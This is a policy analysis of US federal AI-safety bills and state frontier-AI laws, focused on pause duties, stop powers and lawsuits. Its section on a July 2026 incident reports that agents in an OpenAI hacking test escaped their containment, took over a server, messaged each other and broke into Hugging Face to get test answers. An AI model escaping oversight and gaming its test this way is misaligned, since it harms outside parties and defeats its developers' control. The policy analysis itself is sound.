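The original **FRONTIER Act** grew out of a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced on 23 July included an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. *The FRONTIER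 Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that these orders could also apply to a model a company was using only internally.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. A present chance of mass harm therefore apparently counts as imminent whether or not the harm itself is close. On day 50, a dangerous model on an insecure server arguably qualifies, even if no one has tried to steal it yet.

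The Secretary might not hear about an alarming test result, however, because it is not among the bill's reportable incidents, which include theft of the weights, loss of control and certain kinds of deception. A warning would most likely come from one of the independent organisations that the bill would license to assess "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives it a reason to be strict, which a verifier paid by the developer might otherwise lack.

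Under the July text, the verifiers would judge protection adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, instead of applying a fixed safety standard. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion. It would pass if its expected benefits were $10 billion, but would need better safeguards if they were $500 million. Counting benefits has some merit, but this test would be most lenient towards the most valuable models, which a company would also be most reluctant to pause.

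The framework duty itself resembles California's. It covers nine topics, none of which is a condition for stopping a training run, and it lets a developer publish the justification for a change up to 30 days afterwards. But the July text also orders a Commerce official to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address at least those nine topics. The official could arguably add a pause clause without further action by Congress.

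*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, explains that the sponsors replaced the June draft's blanket ban on state rules for AI development with a narrower ban on new state requirements for transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A duty to pause falls outside these categories, so states might still have been able to impose one, even though they could not require additional reports.

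Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the new version has no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verifiers, but it has no comparable provision on training, at least in Hashim and colleagues' account.

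The main advantage of licensing is that a slow regulator delays a model's release, so the developer bears the consequences of understaffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a different federal blueprint, under which the government would have to test a model before release but could not block it. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. Licensing is especially open to the prior restraint objection, but Schiff proposed it regardless.

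**The SAFE AI Act**, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes further than the other measures in regulating development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

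Another provision comes closer to the clause missing from the state laws. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require a company to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development, and to "adhere to" those limits. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

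Unlike a conditional pause, these limits would apply whether or not anyone had found a danger. If a company had agreed to use no more than 10²⁶ operations on a model this year, the hypothetical run would have to stop on day 67. The run would continue on day 50, despite the alarming test, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. But CAISI could require the company to write a limit and keep to it, which no American state can do under its framework law.

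The act's delayed start is a serious weakness. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care usually means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. SB 1047 also contained such a duty, but the Senate bill would override state AI laws. A weak final text could therefore remove the California, New York and Illinois framework duties without replacing them with anything stricter.

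In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), to qualify, a danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. A model that helped people make chemical weapons would apparently not qualify on that ground alone, although the FRONTIER Act covers it. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

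Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, reports that the department would then have to ask a judge to block the release. Much would depend on how the judge read "imminent", since a company could argue that a catastrophe is not imminent until somebody is trying to cause one. The bill would also cover a model's use, so it might apply to staff using the day-50 model, but there is no sign that it would stop the training run.

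The draft would let the federal government seek the kind of pre-harm court order that Anthropic opposed in California in 2024, but it sets a high threshold. Critics paid more attention to the threshold. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That could happen if the draft's conditions replaced broader powers the government already has, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models in June. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

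Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI systems that already exist. That is a fair worry about a ban based on traits, because a developer may not be able to tell in advance which traits a training run will produce. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

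### Two other kinds of federal stop

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a bill before Congress introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up federal testing of advanced models and bar developers from deploying one unless they took part. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty at no less than $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's $1 million for each violation. But the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules, so a developer that cooperated and got terrible test results would not necessarily have to stop.

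The other idea is a kill switch. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, connects the bill's introduction to a cyber incident that month involving an OpenAI model. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September. This power is useful once something has gone wrong, but it offers little protection against stolen weights, because the company can shut down only the copies it controls.

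### How close any of this is to becoming law

None of these proposals is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on their bill, Kennedy's bill or Sanders's ban, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

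The newest proposals are at an early stage. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its three sponsors published on 2 December. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the December proposals, so these are better understood as opening positions for the next Congress than as candidates for passage in this one.

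### Routes that need no new statute

Two state attorneys general secured a limited power to stop OpenAI's model releases without relying on any AI law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states supervised its charitable assets. When it restructured in October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object if it accepted certain conditions. Under the Delaware attorney general's Statement of No Objection, a safety and security committee of the nonprofit can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, directors of the for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

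The committee's power is broader than the pause clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because it does not depend on a model reaching a threshold, but narrower in that the stated example is a halt to release, not training. The committee also belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit. An attorney general could presumably sue if the company took the power away, but probably not if the committee chose not to use it. The method does not transfer well to other developers. Google and Meta were never charities, so no official has the same leverage over them.

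Public Citizen and other nonprofits are seeking a much broader halt through the courts. On 12 November 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

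California's Unfair Competition Law is a plausible basis for seeking a stop, because it lets a court order a business to end an "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practice. Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits might do this by showing that they diverted staff and funds to respond to the companies' conduct. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about doctors and the insurer Aetna.

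The companies could argue that the legislature already chose how to regulate them when it passed SB 53. That defense is weakened by *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that a business is protected only if the legislature actually permitted its conduct, not if it merely failed to prohibit it. SB 53 does not permit anyone to train a dangerous model. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because California judges may decline to use the unfair competition law to settle complex economic policy, and an order to stop frontier development would require a judge to decide which models count and when work may resume. The case seems unlikely to produce a general halt, though the companies may have to disclose useful documents if it survives long enough.

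The White House has also acted without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Officials can quickly set up an arrangement like this, but their successors can drop it with equal speed.

Others want the companies or governments to agree on a slower pace. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. State legislators called for a negotiated pacing framework in September. The congressional response to the employees' statement, the Self-Improving AI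 Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. CAISI would collect evidence that a pacing agreement would need, but the bill would not slow anyone down.

### Why most of the proposals stop at release

Of the eight federal proposals, the July FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the superintelligence ban clearly apply to development. The other five apply to a model's release, use or operation. None contains a plain conditional pause.

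The preference for halting release rather than training fits the enforcement explanation fairly well, since a halt to sales is much easier to check. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, who want to limit development, also want government evaluators on site. But the difficulty of inspection doesn't explain why the state laws do not require developers to write their own stopping conditions.

Capability thresholds seem hard to draft, and sponsors seem to have learned to avoid drafting them. No federal proposal appears to write a particular capability test into the statute. Most leave an official to recognise the danger, and the SAFE AI Act lets CAISI require companies to specify limits on growth. The European drafters had already done something similar in Measure 4.2, which lets developers set the criteria. A legislature that found the threshold too hard to define could have delegated the task in the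 same way.

The timing of the eight proposals favours the political explanation. Only Hawley and Blumenthal's dates from 2025; the rest appeared after June 2026, when AI systems had begun breaking into other companies' computers. More politicians now wanted to be seen trying to stop a dangerous model, while the First Amendment had not changed and tests of dangerous capabilities had not suddenly become reliable. Still, introducing a bill takes little effort, and the stop provisions in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act got much further than any of these proposals before a governor removed or vetoed them.

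The three newest bills would also let states impose stricter requirements. If Congress passed any of them as written, California could still require developers to pause.

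## What is lost without a pause duty

No American law required developers to pause before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws, so the three laws removed no existing duty. Critics who describe a loss are comparing these laws with ones that might have existed. Part of that loss has little to do with the statutes, because companies could always revoke their old promises to pause. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing is the best real case for judging what a pause duty would have changed. A pause clause of the kind companies used to write would probably not have prevented the intrusion, but a clause about failed containment might have.

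### What a conditional pause was meant to do

A conditional pause had five purposes, and the state laws serve some of them much better than others.

| Purpose | What the state laws do | What the claimed loss rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the response before commercial pressure arrives | Weaken it: a developer may commit itself, then change its mind | Statutory text and Anthropic's withdrawal |
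| Get developers to build safeguards early | Weaken it: publicity at release replaces the threat of delay | Mostly inference |
| Cover training and internal use | Keep duties to describe and report; lose any duty to stop | Statutory text and the Hugging Face case |
| Give staff and outsiders a clear breach to report | Keep it for promises in a framework; lose it otherwise | Statutory text |
| Assure rivals that others will stop | Lose it | Inference from incentives |

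It is better to decide in advance when to pause because managers are poorly placed to decide during a training run. By then they have a launch date, investors and a rival to think about, and the test result is often ambiguous enough to support whatever they would like to do. The state laws let a developer commit early, but they also let it drop the commitment partway through the run. Most of this loss predates the laws. Anthropic withdrew its promise from a voluntary policy, and could have done so if no state had legislated. Requiring every framework to contain a pause clause, while keeping the 30-day rule on revisions, would have helped only a little, since a developer could have replaced a strict clause with a weak one.

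The threat of a pause also gives a developer a reason to start work on safeguards early. Suppose better server security takes 60 days to build, and a test on day 50 of a training run gives an alarming result. A developer that starts the work that day must pause for 60 days. One that started on the first day of the run must pause for ten, and one that started ten days before the run doesn't have to pause at all. Without the duty, starting late would not delay training.

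This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic credits its old policy with improving its filters for dangerous requests. But OpenAI, which had a voluntary pause clause throughout, stopped some internal work on its Astra model to strengthen security only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Fortune (2026) quotes the company calling the improvements "substantial engineering work". OpenAI could revoke its clause, which evidently did not get that work done in time, and it is only a guess that a legal duty might have.

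A pause clause also makes misconduct easier to report. California's act protects staff who report either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If a developer's framework has a pause clause and managers train past its trigger, an employee can report a violation. Without the clause, she has to argue that the danger itself is specific and substantial, and the available tests give her little support. Engineers outside the act's special protections cannot use the danger ground. They can report lawbreaking under California's general whistleblower law, but without a pause clause there may be no violation to report.

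*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. Those who do qualify are strongly protected. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

As the two-company example showed, a developer can be sure its rivals will pause only if a rule binds them. Published frameworks let developers read each other's promises but not rely on them, because a developer can revise its framework partway through a run. The voluntary promises were no more reliable, since they made exceptions for when competitors were careless. The states therefore declined to create a new assurance rather than removing an existing one. How much difference a common pause rule would make is unknown, because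 frontier developers have not yet competed under one.

### The critics' complaint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that if a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require the company to mitigate that risk at all. ARI adds that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about such risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

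The second claim goes slightly too far, because a framework with no mitigations would probably not meet the act's definition of a framework. But the act sets no minimum for mitigations, so the first claim is right in practice. Suppose that a month after release, new tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the developer has promised in its framework only that senior managers will review new findings. The developer can hold the review, keep selling the model and comply with SB 53, though it might violate another law.

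Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, now thinks Newsom made a mistake when he rejected SB 1047 in favour of the narrower law, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model could hack, with some safeguards switched off so that the score would reflect the model's full ability. The model ran as many separate agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into it to get them. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said that it had never intended to release the research model.

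OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, according to the technical report that OpenAI later published.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, a day after agents took over an internal server | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
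| 4–6 July | The server fails and staff discover the takeover | OpenAI takes the server offline and fixes the known flaws |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | None needed, as far as staff know |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in | It informs Hugging Face, then the public |

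The agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its leaders had not realized, for instance, that the agents were messaging one another.

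### How officials responded

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, telling the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from this type of hacking test until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly. This request amounts to a conditional pause, since it names an activity to stop and a condition for resuming it. However, a letter cannot compel a company to stop. The signatories cited consumer protection and data privacy law, and none came from California, New York or Illinois.

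California opened its own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission is likely to escalate its probe of OpenAI and other developers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reports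 in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither Xinhua's nor Boone's account of the claims includes a breach of SB 53. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 provides only for penalties, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices.

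### Which duties applied

Of the three framework duties, only SB 53's was in force during the intrusion.

One of its ten topics is catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight, which seems to describe what happened. But the act does not define "internal use", so OpenAI could argue that a test does not count. Even if a test does count, OpenAI would have broken the rule only by departing from its own framework. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, though an uncontrolled hacking model might pose such a risk even if this break-in came nowhere near a catastrophe.

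Whether OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion is debatable. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or catastrophic harm from it, so it could qualify as a critical safety incident only under the provision on models that deceive their developers. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, and a lawyer could argue that they did so by deception. The lawyer could also argue that the exception for tests designed to elicit such behaviour did not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack assigned targets. But the state said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho.

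The New York and Illinois framework duties would have raised the same problem if they had already applied. An Illinois auditor could have examined the warnings from May and June, but probably months later. New York's original bill might have done more. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasts the bill's coverage of potential harm with California's rule that hacking must be reported only if it causes physical harm.

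### Would any stop have come in time?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had an old-style pause clause for models that were Critical in cybersecurity. The clause did not prevent the intrusion because a capability trigger works only after someone has measured the capability, and the agents escaped from a test meant to measure theirs. Anthropic's 2025 policy would probably have done no better, since its pause depended on abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, not on hacking.

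Making such a clause compulsory would not have fixed this. A pause on training might even have allowed the test to continue, because a developer normally needs to keep testing a paused model to learn when training can resume. SB 1047 exempted reasonable evaluation from its ban on risky use for a similar reason.

A trigger based on containment would have had a much better chance. Suppose a clause had required OpenAI to stop training and testing any model whose agents escaped their environment, until an outside verifier had checked the repairs. Agents first reached the internet through the internal server on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Even if OpenAI had recognised the problem only at the alert on 27 June, it would have had 14 days before the break-in. The on-call staff would have had no discretion to let the test continue. Writing such a clause in 2025 would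 not have taken unusual foresight, since SB 53's list of topics includes models that get round oversight.

Even this clause might have failed. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July, repaired the flaws it knew about, and resumed. The agents then escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. A verifier who checked only the repairs would have approved the restart, though one who asked why the agents were exchanging messages might not have. An earlier stop might also have helped because OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and the model may have learned its later behaviour from that period. The technical report establishes only that the training and the agents' access overlapped.

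A ban on deployment would not have affected the test, because OpenAI kept the model for research. Pennsylvania's attorney general's office incorrectly wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" it.

An official can use a stop power only after learning of the danger. The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. If SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline had applied to the escape on 26 May, and OpenAI had recognised it that day, the company would have had to tell the state by 10 June, a month before the break-in. If the 15 days had started with the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion.

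The federal kill switch bill introduced after the incident might not have solved this problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so its reporting rule would apparently not have covered the intrusion, even though the bill names it as an example of the danger.

### The defence of disclosure

Defenders of the state laws, such as Ziosi and co-authors, see disclosure as a way to learn what later rules should contain. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

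The intrusion supports part of this defence. Legislators who wrote a pause duty in 2025 would very likely have copied the companies' capability thresholds, which would have missed a failure of containment during a test. The position of the fifteen attorneys general shows the opposite risk. They wanted OpenAI to stop the hacking tests, which was reasonable while its test environment was insecure, but developers also use those tests to learn whether a model needs stronger protection. A long ban could leave OpenAI with an equally dangerous model and less knowledge of the danger.

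The evidence-gathering part of the defence is weaker. Later rules should draw on events like the break-in, but the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI knew of more than 50 other losses of control that the public did not know about. California's annual incident reports will cover only critical safety incidents, so they may omit all of these.

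Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature can amend it, but the yearly review that the act requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed here.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the amendment would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would fill much of the gap in the evidence without requiring anyone to pause.

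Ordinary negligence law also provides some protection. A company that carelessly injures someone can owe compensation whether or not an AI statute applies, and SB 53 leaves such duties intact. Florida included a negligence claim in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026). In a case about a test like OpenAI's, a jury could decide that a reasonable developer would have stopped after the June alert, and that possibility gives developers some reason to stop the next time.

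But negligence law is a poor substitute for a pause in the cases that matter most. People normally cannot sue until someone has been harmed. California courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak. Money also cannot make up for deaths, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than a company could pay. Even without counting deaths, a $100 billion disaster would cost about a year and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

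Bonta's suit avoids some of these limits. Unlike the nonprofits suing the AI companies, an attorney general can bring an unfair competition claim without having lost money. A judge could order OpenAI to meet specified conditions before it runs similar tests again, which would come close to a conditional pause. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the break-in, and OpenAI has been free to decide when its tests are safe enough to resume.
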